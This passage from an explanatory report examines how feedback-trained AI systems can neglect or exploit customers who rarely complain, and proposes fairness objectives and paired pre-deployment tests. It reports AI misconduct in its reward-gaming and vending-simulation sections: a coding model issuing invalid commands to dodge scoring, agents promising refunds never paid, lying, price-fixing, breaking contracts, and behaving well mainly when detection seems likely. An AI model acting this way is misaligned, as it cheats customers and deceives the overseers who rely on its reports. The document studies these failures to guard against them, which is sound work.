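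Newer models can target vulnerable people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 of 15 models used a customer's distress or money troubles to push a company's hidden goal, but this behaviour was prompted by an instruction, not by training on feedback. None of these studies repeated the 2% experiment on a current model, so it remains unclear how easily feedback alone would produce the same behaviour today.

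### People who give no feedback

Ratings can be misleading, and most people never give them. If a company trains only on rated conversations, its training data leaves out the people who stay silent.

Suppose a company tests two styles of answer on 500 vocal users, 20% of whom leave a rating, and 500 quiet users, 2% of whom do. It gets 100 ratings from the vocal users and 10 from the quiet ones.

| | Vocal users satisfied | Quiet users satisfied | Positive ratings | All users satisfied |
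|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 80% | 40% | 76% | 60% |
| Style B | 70% | 80% | 71% | 75% |

Style A gets better ratings without anyone giving a false one, although style B satisfies more people and A fails most of the people who stay quiet.

Meta's method kept silent users in the data by counting every answer without a heart as a failure. But this treats a contented person who never leaves hearts the same as someone who got a useless answer. Han and colleagues also increased the proportion of hearts to 10% of their million training examples. This gave the reward model more successes to learn from, but they still came from people who tend to leave hearts.

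A model can also learn to cause gaps in the data. Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, used to discard training examples in which its model Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its score. The company fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The same thing could happen in customer service if a company ignores unrated conversations, because an answer that makes an angry customer give up without leaving a rating will score better than one that gets a thumbs-down.

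Whether users rate a reply also depends on what the chatbot has just done. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, found that users tended not to rate an early clarifying question but did rate the final answer. A reward model trained on those ratings scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues judged these signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose examples for another stage of training.

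### Correcting for silence and misleading ratings

The simplest correction is to give more weight to ratings from people who rarely leave them. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, because each rating counts in inverse proportion to the chance of getting it. In the example, a vocal user's rating would count 5 times and a quiet user's 50 times. Style A then scores (80 × 5 + 4 × 50)/1,000, or 60%, and style B scores 75%. Both match the true figures.

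Weighting requires no new data, but it makes the estimate less precise. The ten ratings from quiet users now carry half the total weight, and the 110 weighted ratings are only about as informative as 36 equally weighted ones. Weighting also assumes that the quiet users who leave ratings are typical of those who don't. If quiet users respond only when they are pleased, weighting will make the result worse, and no weight can recover the views of people who never respond.

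**Asking a random sample** deals with this better. The company chooses conversations at random and asks those users for a rating, whether or not they would have offered one. The choice must not depend on anything the model does, or the model might learn to avoid being rated. Some people will not reply. If 600 out of 1,000 do, and 540 of them are satisfied, the company knows only that between 54% and 94% of the sample is satisfied. It can narrow the range by paying some of the others to answer. Even if everyone replied, I would not expect the ratings to reveal harm that users have not noticed.

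**Waiting for the outcome** can reveal some of that harm. A traveller who believes a chatbot's false booking confirmation will praise the chatbot, but the company can check the next day whether the booking exists. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This is difficult because many things besides one answer affect what happens weeks later. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, can be much harder to predict.

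Continued use is a poor outcome to train a model on, because people who are unlikely to complain stay whether or not the service is good. Training on it can also lead a model to change what its users want. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) simulated a system that recommended political content and learned to maximize engagement over time. It consistently learned to polarize people with its early recommendations so that they would respond more reliably to later ones. It is safer to train on an outcome that the model cannot improve by changing what people want, such as whether a refund arrived.

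**Raters other than the affected user** are harder for a model to target. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A company can also have annotators rate conversations from users who never rate anything themselves. Nie and colleagues used comparisons by trained annotators as their main reward, drawing the conversations from real traffic and adjusting the sample so that, for example, no chatbot character supplied more than 3% of it. A company could similarly set a minimum share for quiet users.

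Outside raters can still miss harm, as GPT-4o-mini did in the booking conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over people's judgements. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did little to change how often the chatbot did so. Raters need to see everything the model did, including failed commands, and they need a specific question, such as whether the customer left knowing that the booking had failed. Meta's annotators mostly judged which answer was more engaging, and a flattering answer can win that comparison no matter who the rater is.

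Even if every user gave accurate ratings, the 2% would have only 2% of the weight in an average, so a company that wants to protect them also has to change the objective.

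## Building protection into the objective

A company whose objective is an average over everyone can gain by treating a small group badly, even when it knows exactly how badly it treats them. To prevent this, the designer has to decide whose burdens the objective counts and how much weight each burden gets.

The waiting service divides 100 minutes of waiting between customers A and B. Each minute adds 0.004 expected complaints if A waits and 0.001 if B waits, so minimizing complaints makes B wait all 100 minutes.

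### Listing the people affected

An optimizer tends to push any cost its objective omits as far as it can, so a designer should start by listing everyone who might bear one. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, set out six steps:

1. Write down the original objective and the goals behind it.
2. List everyone it affects, what they want, and how it harms or benefits them.
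3. Work out why the objective missed these effects. The cause may be ignorance, a mistaken assumption or a focus on short-term gains.
4. Choose a way to quantify them, such as a cost-benefit analysis, a limit or a tax.
5. Look for feedback loops that could make the effects grow.
6. Decide whether to correct them in daily operations, rules, monitoring or long-term planning.

In one of their examples, a company gives employees separate time slots at the water cooler to save time. The employees lose conversations they enjoyed, and the company loses some of the ideas and trust that came from them. Nokhiz and colleagues call these employees external stakeholders, because nobody included their goals in the objective. B is external in the same sense, despite being a paying customer. The waiting service's list should also include callers who hung up before anyone answered, the child B collects late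 from school, and staff who would have to work faster if the service promised shorter waits.

Not everyone with something to lose belongs on the list of people to protect. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) considers the owner of a for-profit prison whose business a new system would heavily affect. One way to exclude the owner is to count only people who are owed a moral or contractual obligation. The paper also describes a scheme that classifies stakeholders by their power, their legitimacy and the urgency of their claims. Ranking people by power would be a mistake here, because those who are unlikely to complain usually have little of it.

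Nokhiz and colleagues bring the effects into the objective by adding *γ* × harm − *δ* × benefit to the company's own costs. They adjust the weights partly in response to stakeholders' input. This could repeat the original problem, since the weight on B's wait may never rise if B reports nothing. A large benefit to A could also cancel out a harm to B. It is safer to give B's wait its own term, based on minutes the service records itself.

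### Five methods compared

In this table, *a* and *b* are the minutes that A and B wait, and they always add up to 100.

| Method | Rule | A waits | B waits | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Minimize 0.004*a* + 0.001*b* | 0 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Price on every minute | Add *c*(*a* + *b*) to the complaints | 0 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Ceiling | Allow nobody to wait more than 60 minutes | 40 | 60 | 0.22 |
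| Worst-off person | Minimize the larger of *a* and *b* | 50 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Worst-off person, if a minute hurts B twice as much | Minimize the larger of *a* and 2*b* | 67 | 33 | 0.30 |
| More weight on longer waits | Add 0.00003(*a*² + *b*²) to the complaints | 25 | 75 | 0.175 |
| No effect of complaint propensity | Keep the waits the same if A and B swap complaint rates | 50 | 50 | 0.25 |

Every method that shortens B's wait raises the complaint count. A manager who still earned a bonus for low complaints would have a reason to switch the protection off, so the service has to change its targets when it adds the protection.

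### A price or a ceiling

A price on every minute of waiting cannot change how the service splits a fixed total, but it gives the service a reason to shorten the total when it can. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) points out that an optimization strictly separates what the decision-maker controls from what the decision-maker takes as given. The service has taken the 100 minutes as given, although it could reduce them by hiring more staff.

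Suppose each complaint costs the service £20, a minute of B's waiting costs it 2p on average, and extra staff could remove that minute for 5p. The service will leave B waiting. If the designer adds a price of 4p for every minute of waiting, whether or not anyone complains, B's minute costs 6p and hiring becomes worthwhile. But any waiting that remains still goes to B.

A limit on each wait gives B a guarantee that is easy to explain and check. With a 60-minute limit, B waits 60 minutes and A waits 40. The service still has a reason to keep every quiet customer waiting for the full 60 minutes, and it cannot meet the limit on a day with more than 120 minutes of waiting to divide between A and B. B could also wait an hour on every call, so the designer should limit the total wait over a month too.

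A relative limit still works on busy days. Nokhiz and colleagues borrow one from American hiring guidelines, which flag possible bias when one group's hiring rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If the shorter wait had to be at least 80% of the longer one, A would wait about 44 minutes and B about 56. If this were the only rule, the service could satisfy it by making A wait longer without helping B.

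### Minimizing the worst-off person's burden

If the service minimizes the longer of the two waits, each customer waits 50 minutes. If a minute of waiting hurts B twice as much, perhaps because B is in pain, their hardship is equal when A waits twice as long as B, which is about 67 minutes for A and 33 for B.

The result depends heavily on how the service measures burden. If it minimized the larger of the two customers' expected complaints, it would set 0.004*a* equal to 0.001*b*, making A wait 20 minutes and B wait 80. An objective meant to help the worst-off customer would then protect A, who is more likely to complain.

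This method also doesn't count how much everyone else loses. If three customers wait 50, 10 and 10 minutes, making all three wait 49 minutes counts as an improvement, although it raises the total from 70 minutes to 147.

### Giving more weight to heavier burdens

A less extreme option is to count everyone's burden but give more weight to the heaviest. For two people, one such measure is the power mean:

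*M* = ((*a*^*p* + *b*^*p*)/2)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this measure is the ordinary average. As *p* grows, the measure approaches the larger burden. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) derives this family of measures from a list of axioms. One axiom, about moving harm from worse-off people to better-off people, requires *p* to be at least 1.

With *p* = 2, making B wait all 100 minutes is as bad as making both customers wait about 71 minutes each, so the service should prefer 60 minutes each, even though the total rises to 120. With *p* = 1, only the total matters, so the service should prefer to make B wait the 100 minutes. The designer has to choose how much extra total burden to accept for a more equal split, and no value of *p* is neutral.

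The sum of squares in the table uses the same idea. The resulting compromise is waits of 25 and 75 minutes, where one more minute for either customer would add 0.0055 to the score. A larger weight on the squares would bring the waits closer together.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalized Gini function, which ranks people from worst-off to best-off and gives the worst-off the largest weight. The function is harder to tune in the waiting example. Suppose the designer adds *k* times the Gini measure to the complaints, with a weight of 2/3 on the longer wait and 1/3 on the shorter. B waits all 100 minutes if *k* is below 0.009, and the customers split the time evenly if it is above.

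Another candidate is Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits together. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) cites a proof by Mandal and Gan that, of several common fairness objectives, only Nash welfare satisfies all of their axioms. But according to *To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024), power means and Gini functions each follow uniquely from axioms of their own, so people who disagreed about the objective would mostly disagree about the axioms instead. To use Nash welfare, a service would first have to convert waits into benefits, such as the time each customer has left in the day. If it minimized the product of the waits instead, it would give B all 100 minutes, because the product of 0 and 100 is zero.

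Designers also disagree about when to apply these functions. Suppose A waits 100 minutes one day and B waits 100 minutes the next. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* applies the function to each party's average result, so this schedule would count as perfectly equal. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) applies it to the result each time, so a very long wait would count every day. Averages seem reasonable for sharing out weekend shifts, but each wait matters when patients are in pain.

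### Ignoring complaint propensity

The last method requires the decision *D* to depend on a person's need *n* and to stay the same when only their complaint propensity *q* changes:

*D*(*n*, *q*) = *D*(*n*, *q*′)

A complaint can still affect the decision if it reveals something about need. The FCA's cap on renewal prices is a similar rule, since it limits an existing customer's price to what the same person would be charged as a new customer.

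If A and B have equal needs, an even split, a coin toss, and a three-hour wait for everyone all satisfy this rule. The rule removes one bad reason for imposing a burden but does not limit its size, so it works best alongside a ceiling on waits or extra weight on long ones.

In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed a more general version, in which a system must treat similar people alike. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues object in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) that this requires a fixed measure of similarity, which is difficult to define for real tasks. A call centre may be able to define equal need fairly easily, but two doctors may disagree about which of their patients are alike.

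### Why deleting the complaint record fails

Deleting customers' complaint histories may not satisfy this rule, because other data can predict who will complain. *Equity in 311 Reporting* compared New York buildings where a model predicted heating violations but nobody complained with buildings where people complained but the model predicted no violations. The buildings without complaints were in neighbourhoods with lower rents and incomes, higher unemployment and more people with limited English. Liu and colleagues found a similar link between income and reports about street trees.

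Suppose the waiting service has equal numbers of customers like A and customers like B, and it deletes their complaint histories but keeps their addresses. In the north of the city, 80% of customers are like A, and in the south 80% are like B. The average complaint rate is then 0.0034 per minute in the north and 0.0016 in the south. Whenever the service divides 100 minutes of waiting between a northerner and a southerner, it makes the southerner wait all 100. Customers like B wait 80 minutes on average and customers like A wait 20, even though the service no longer has a record of which customers are which.

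Deleting addresses as well might not help for long, because the service may hold dozens of other clues about who will complain. It also has good reasons to keep some of them. For example, it needs to know a customer's language to find an interpreter. As long as the objective rewards fewer complaints, anything that predicts complaints remains useful to the optimizer.

A better approach is to change the objective and keep the complaint histories for testing, where the optimizer cannot use them. The designer can then compare the waits of quiet and vocal customers with equal needs and add the gap to the objective as a penalty. In this example, any penalty above 0.0015 expected complaints per minute of gap would restore the even split.

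### Groups that leave without complaining

Hashimoto and colleagues studied a related problem in 2018. Most machine learning models are trained to minimize average error, so a small group can get poor results without affecting the average much. If members of that group leave, the next model has less data about them and serves them even worse. In one of their simulations, two groups started with equal numbers and similarly accurate results. Small random differences were enough to start this cycle, and after 500 rounds of retraining one group had almost no members left.

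Their remedy, distributionally robust optimization, does not need to know who belongs to which group. It minimizes the worst average error that could result from changing the mix of users within a set distance. In practice, for a chosen threshold *η*, training minimizes the average of:

(max(error − *η*, 0))²

Training ignores errors below the threshold and gives large errors heavy weight. If every group makes up at least a share *α* of users, a distance of (1/*α* − 1)² is enough to ensure that no group's average error exceeds the worst case. When *α* is 20%, this distance is 16. Smaller groups require a larger distance, which means training has to guard against more extreme mixes of users.

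Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on software that suggests the next word in a tweet. They hired 1,000 people online to copy tweets written in African-American English or Standard American English, then used their answers to simulate who would keep using the software. In the minority group, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly in the other group.

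The method can mistake faulty or malicious data for a neglected minority, because both produce large errors. Its authors consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions. The method also needs a measure of error for everyone, including people who say nothing. Next-word prediction meets this requirement, because software can check its guesses without asking the user. But if the waiting service treated complaints as errors, robust training would give extra weight to A.

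### Max-min training for language models

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the worst-off objective to language models. The usual method trains one reward model on everyone's preferences, which averages them in proportion to how much feedback each group gives. In a test with two groups that wanted different kinds of answers, the reward model became worse at predicting the minority's choices as the majority grew:

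| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time.

Max-min training starts by sorting users into groups with similar preferences and training a reward model for each. It then repeatedly finds the group that the language model currently serves worst and updates the model in that group's favour. The objective is:

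maximize over models *π*: the lowest group reward − *β* × (distance of *π* from the original model)

In the same two-group test, answers from the max-min model beat the original model's answers 57.5% of the time for one group and 60.0% for the other. A model trained on a single reward from a 10-to-1 mix scored 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority, so the majority lost nothing under max-min in this case. But GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the answers, and the final comparison used only 50 prompts.

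Max-min training would be dangerous if the rewards were raw user ratings. In the earlier chatbot example, manipulating the gameable 2% of users raised the average rating by only 0.012. The same manipulation would raise the lowest group's rating from 0.3 to 0.8, so max-min training would favour it far more strongly than training on the average rating would. The reward therefore has to measure whether the answer was good for the person. Max-min training also groups users by the preferences they express, so it cannot place someone who never expresses any.

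Newer work tries to serve every group without concentrating on the worst-off. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue that a common training method favours dominant preferences when users want different things, because it scores each answer relative to other answers in the same batch. Their version compares each score with past scores from users who have similar preferences, and it learned faster and earned higher rewards.

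*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a distortion guarantee for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. Distortion is the benefit a group would get from the best single policy for it divided by the benefit it actually gets, so a score of 1 means that the system matches that policy. In a test with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, the paper's method had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-served group. A method that optimized for the whole population scored 1.28, which was worse than serving the coffees at random (1.12). The population-wide method had raised the average benefit but lowered the benefit to several groups.

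This approach needs a list of groups in advance and information about which ones each user belongs to. It also needs more data as the smallest group shrinks. A group that rarely complains gets no guarantee of its own if nobody has thought to list it.

A company can also give more weight to poorly served people when it decides whom to ask for feedback. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) had AI models guess simulated users' preferences and obtained true answers for only 20% of the comparisons. Their method chose questions that would correct the largest expected errors, with extra weight for a chosen group and for people whose preferences the data represented badly. It achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that true answers to every question would have brought. But changing the weights altered the trained model's scores by at most 0.13 percentage points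 in the two datasets where they tried it, so most of the benefit seems to have come from asking informative questions.

### Agents that consider other people

An AI agent that carries out tasks may affect people whom its designer never listed. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, describe agents that earn part of their reward from how well off they leave others. When a task ends, the total is roughly:

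*α*₁ × the agent's own reward + *α*₂ × other people's estimated future welfare

The weights are called caring coefficients. Because the agent may not know what other people want, it considers several possibilities and uses their average or the worst case. Another variant counts only losses compared with the start. This would serve a customer who already waits 80 minutes poorly, because the agent would earn nothing for shortening the wait. If the penalty comes at the end, the agent may also avoid finishing. For example, a customer service agent might keep a difficult case open indefinitely.

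In one example, an agent, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's flowers. Each step subtracts 1 point, and Alice loses 20 whenever someone tramples the flowers. An agent that gives Alice no weight walks through them. With a weight of 1, it walks around them. With a weight of 10, preventing one trampling is worth 200 points, so the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence that also keeps Bob out.

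The agent needs data showing that Alice loses 20. If it learned her preferences from complaints and she never complained, it would walk through the garden. Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that needs less information about how much people mind. The agent earns a reward for leaving others able to do what they may want to do next, which in customer service could include cancelling a contract or lodging an appeal.

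### Costs moved to someone else

The fence protects Alice but forces Bob to take a longer route. A ceiling on waiting times can also protect one person by shifting the burden to another. Suppose the service has a third customer, C, who adds 0.002 expected complaints per minute of waiting. A 60-minute ceiling moves 40 minutes of waiting from B to C, the next least likely to complain, and A still does not wait. A designer who checked only B's wait would think the ceiling had worked.

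Ding and colleagues found this kind of trade-off when they doubled the weight on a randomly chosen 10% of simulated users. That group received over a third of the feedback budget, and the accuracy of its data rose by 9 to 10 percentage points. But accuracy fell on average and among the 10% of users with the least accurate data. Giving extra weight to anyone with inaccurate data reversed part of this loss. Extra weight for a named group therefore works better alongside a general weight on heavy burdens, and the designer should check the results for everyone on the original list.

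### Lost efficiency

Protection need not waste anything. The two customers wait 100 minutes in total under every split, and only the number of complaints changes. If a complaint costs £20, moving from B waiting all 100 minutes to an even split costs the service £3 per pair of customers, which it had been saving by making B wait.

In other cases, a fairer split reduces the total. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compared AI agents in Clean Up, a simulated game where they harvest apples. The most productive set of agents harvested 1,405 apples but shared them very unequally. The set with the highest Nash welfare harvested 1,353, or 3.7% fewer, and shared them much more evenly. In another game, Commons Harvest, choosing agents by Nash welfare achieved equality only by cutting production to the level of ordinary learning agents. A designer should therefore report the total and the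 worst-off person's result alongside any fairness score, to catch cases where equality comes from making people worse off.

### Disagreements about hardship

People can reasonably disagree about whether a minute hurts B twice as much as it hurts A, and the obvious ways to decide favour A. If the service asks them, A may exaggerate. If A claims that each minute hurts A three times as much as it hurts B, equal hardship would give A 25 minutes and B 75. Valuing their time by their wages can favour A even more. If A earns £40 an hour and B earns £10, an equal loss of earnings gives A 20 minutes and B 80. The designer could instead use facts that do not depend on confidence or income, such as whether a customer is ill or has to wait outdoors.

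The exact ratio may not matter much. If a minute of waiting hurts B between half and twice as much as it hurts A, hardship is equal when A waits between 33 and 67 of the 100 minutes. Making B wait all 100 minutes would equalize hardship only if waiting did not hurt B at all.

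## Testing an AI agent before it is deployed

Training can produce behaviour that nobody specified, so an AI agent may exploit customers who are unlikely to complain even if its designers wrote an objective to protect them. Before a company lets an agent set prices or decide refunds, it should test the agent on realistic cases and record what the agent does.

### Running a vending machine for profit

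*Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI agent evaluation company Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email and sets its own prices. Unhappy customers can write at any time to demand a refund. The model is told in its instructions that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count.

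A refund immediately lowers that balance. Andon Labs lists price, season, weather and the day of the week among the things that affect sales. If refusing refunds does not affect sales, the agent loses only the time it spends on further complaints.

In February 2026, a simulated customer called Bonnie asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a refund on an expired Snickers bar. The model promised her $3.50 and never sent it. Its reasoning, quoted by the website Claude World, began with "Every dollar counts" and then weighed the $3.50 against the time it would take to answer more emails. That time depends on how persistent Bonnie is. The promise probably also delayed her next email, since a customer who expects a refund has no reason to write again for a while. At the end of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

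Later Anthropic models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports no lies about refunds or other deception, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors. When it did refuse to do something unethical, it seemed to do so because of the possible consequences. It once declined to fix prices because this was "risky and probably against the rules". An agent that behaves well for that reason may treat people worse when nobody is likely to notice.

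In June, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were only part of the simulation. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the model also lied to a supplier and fixed prices, but would not commit insurance fraud even when testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits depended less on how much harm an action would do than on how easily someone could detect the action. The evidence for this is thin, but if it is true, customers who rarely complain are at greater risk, because companies learn about much of the harm they cause through complaints.

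Opus 5 followed in July. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*, described it as Anthropic's most aligned model, meaning the one whose behavior best matches what its developers intend. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that in the vending simulation the model ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A good general record on alignment is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle refunds when its score depends on profit.

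Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in September tests, Opus 5.5 refused customers' refunds and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied and still made the most money, with an average final balance of $15,515 compared with $9,235 for Opus 5.5, so dishonesty was evidently not necessary for a high score. But an agent can refuse a refund without lying, so GPT-6 Astra's honesty does not show that it paid what it owed.

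Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up. This sensibly separates lies from mistakes, but a company testing its own agent should count both, because a customer who loses a refund loses the same amount either way.

### How far the vending results carry over

Opus 4.6 was told to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its balance, an extreme instruction that few companies would give a customer service agent. A target for keeping refunds low could have a similar effect, but these runs can't show how strong it would be.

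The tests also included few runs, usually five or six per model. In a separate set of business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The evidence on refunds is even weaker, since some of it consists of one exchange with one customer.

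The models may not have believed that their customers were real, and on at least one occasion Fable 5 plainly did not. A co-founder of the company said in August that it was unclear whether models recognized that they were in an experiment, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

Most importantly, the simulation does not compare customers who differ in patience. An agent that refuses everyone's refund treats people badly without singling out customers who are unlikely to complain.

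### Worse deals that seemed fair

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude briefly interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade, and each received a $100 budget. The agents then negotiated with one another on Slack without consulting the employees.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Some items sold in both mixed markets, with Opus selling them in one and Haiku in the other. Opus got $3.64 more for them on average, a large difference given the median price of $12. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

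Buyers with the weaker model were also worse off. Using all 161 items that sold at least twice, Anthropic estimated that buyers with Haiku paid $2.45 more for the same item than buyers with Opus.

The employees didn't notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. They also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

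The participants were volunteers trading cheap items with colleagues, and people might look more carefully at the price of a car. Anthropic also assigned the models at random, so no one was exploiting the participants' tolerance. But the experiment shows that people can lose money through an agent and still rate the deal as fair. A company that tested a refund agent by asking customers whether they felt fairly treated could miss such a loss. Anthropic found it by comparing what the same item sold for with two different agents.

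### Breaking contracts with cooperative partners

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether agents keep their promises. In its simulation, a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over several weeks while prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. Nothing in the simulation forces either side to do what it agreed.

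The agents broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. They kept doing so when the contracts were easier to satisfy, so bad luck with deliveries does not explain much of this. Telling the agents not to break their contracts, or adding incentives to keep them, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. These changes also significantly reduced the agents' earnings, so a company that cares only about profit has a reason to leave the instruction out.

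High rates of this kind do not show that an agent prefers tolerant victims, because it may break any contract that becomes inconvenient. A tester could check for this preference with two model partners defined by Sajja and colleagues. One complies with the contract whatever happens, while the other complies until it observes a breach and then acts to protect itself. If an agent broke the contract more often with the partner that never reacts, this would be evidence that it exploits tolerance.

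The two partners behave identically until the first breach, so the agent would need a way to tell them apart beforehand, such as a record of earlier contracts. The tester should also compare only first breaches, because later ones depend on how the partner responded.

### Designing a paired test

In a paired test, an AI agent handles two cases that are identical except that one includes a sign that the customer is patient, loyal or unlikely to complain. For example, two customers might each have bought the same £40 kettle on the same day, with the same fault.

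| Sign | Customer likely to put up with more | Customer likely to put up with less |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | "Whenever you get round to it is fine." | "Please deal with this promptly." |
| Loyalty | Account opened in 2012 | Account opened last month |
| Readiness to complain | "I'll leave it with you." | "If you refuse, I'll take it further." |

None of these signs changes what the company owes. It would be a mistake to have the patient customer mention a spare kettle, because the agent could then reasonably serve the other one first. The procedure is:

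1. Collect real requests and remove the personal details. Include refunds that the company clearly owes, refunds that it clearly does not, and cases where the agent has discretion.
2. Write each request in a version with the sign of tolerance, a version with the opposite sign and a neutral version. Keep the length and politeness as similar as possible.
3. Run every version in a fresh session, with the instructions and tools that the agent will have after release. Connect the tools to a copy of the company's systems so that no real money moves.
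4. Record what the agent does, including whether it pays, how much, what price it offers and how many days the customer waits.
5. Compare the versions of each request, and report the results for each type of request separately.

The neutral version helps to explain a gap between impatient and patient customers. If the agent pays 80% of impatient customers, 80% of neutral ones and 70% of patient ones, it is penalizing patience, and the developer has to find out why polite patience counts against people. If the neutral figure is 70% instead, the agent is rewarding pressure, and the developer has to make it less susceptible to threats.

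A gap between how an agent treats patient and impatient customers is most likely to appear in discretionary cases. In clear cases, the agent may pay every refund the company owes and refuse every one it does not, whoever asks. Clear cases are still worth including because any refusal of a valid claim is an error, and a paired test can miss it. Grok 4.7, for example, could show almost no gap while refusing valid claims if it refused both kinds of customer equally often. A developer therefore needs to set a minimum standard of treatment as well as a maximum gap.

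Testers should determine **outcomes** from the company's records, because anyone who read only the conversation with Bonnie would have concluded that she got her $3.50. The records should cover enough time for a promised payment to arrive, and the tester should note how many messages the customer had to send before it did. If the agent refuses, the tester should also note whether it told the customer how to appeal.

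**Follow-up messages** can obscure whether the agent predicted who would argue. If the impatient customer argues after a refusal and the patient customer gives up, a difference in refunds may come from the arguing rather than the prediction. To isolate the prediction, the tester can script the same replies for both customers after the first message. A second round, in which each customer behaves in character, then measures how much persistence increases the refund.

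Some customers will soon use AI assistants that are more persistent than any person would be. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) reports a test of six assistants that tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claims deadline had passed. The assistants could read the live web and send email, but the testers intercepted their outgoing messages and simulated the replies. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to an MP's office. Fable 5.1 told five organizations about an illness in the customer's family and falsely claimed that it explained the late request.

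These assistants acted for the customer, so Vals AI did not measure how a company's agent would respond. But a company could reverse the set-up and have its own agent answer simulated customers. The test should include some messages written by AI assistants. If the company's agent refuses a request at first but approves it after a hundred emails, people without an assistant to send them will receive more of the refusals.

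An agent can also infer a customer's tolerance from clues that nobody expected to reveal it. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to target users by their favourite colour. A tester should therefore vary details such as the customer's address, spelling and fluency in English, and check whether any of them changes the outcome. A difference in outcomes between fluent and less fluent customers would matter even if it had nothing to do with complaints.

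The developer should test the agent with the exact instructions planned for release, then repeat the test with a stronger demand for profit. If a small change in wording makes the agent treat people who are unlikely to complain much worse than others, a manager who later edits the instructions could cause the same problem by accident. If the developer retrains the agent after a failure, the next test should use new cases, because an agent can improve on the old ones by learning their details.

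### How many cases a test needs

Agents do not always give the same answer to the same request, so a small difference between two groups of cases may be luck. Two choices determine how many cases a test needs. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and testers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, and a common choice is 80%. If the agent pays a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other, the number of cases needed in each group is about:

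*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 follows from the two choices. For refund rates of 80% and 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 290 cases in each group.

| Refund rates to tell apart | Cases in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | about 80 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% and 78% | about 6,500 |

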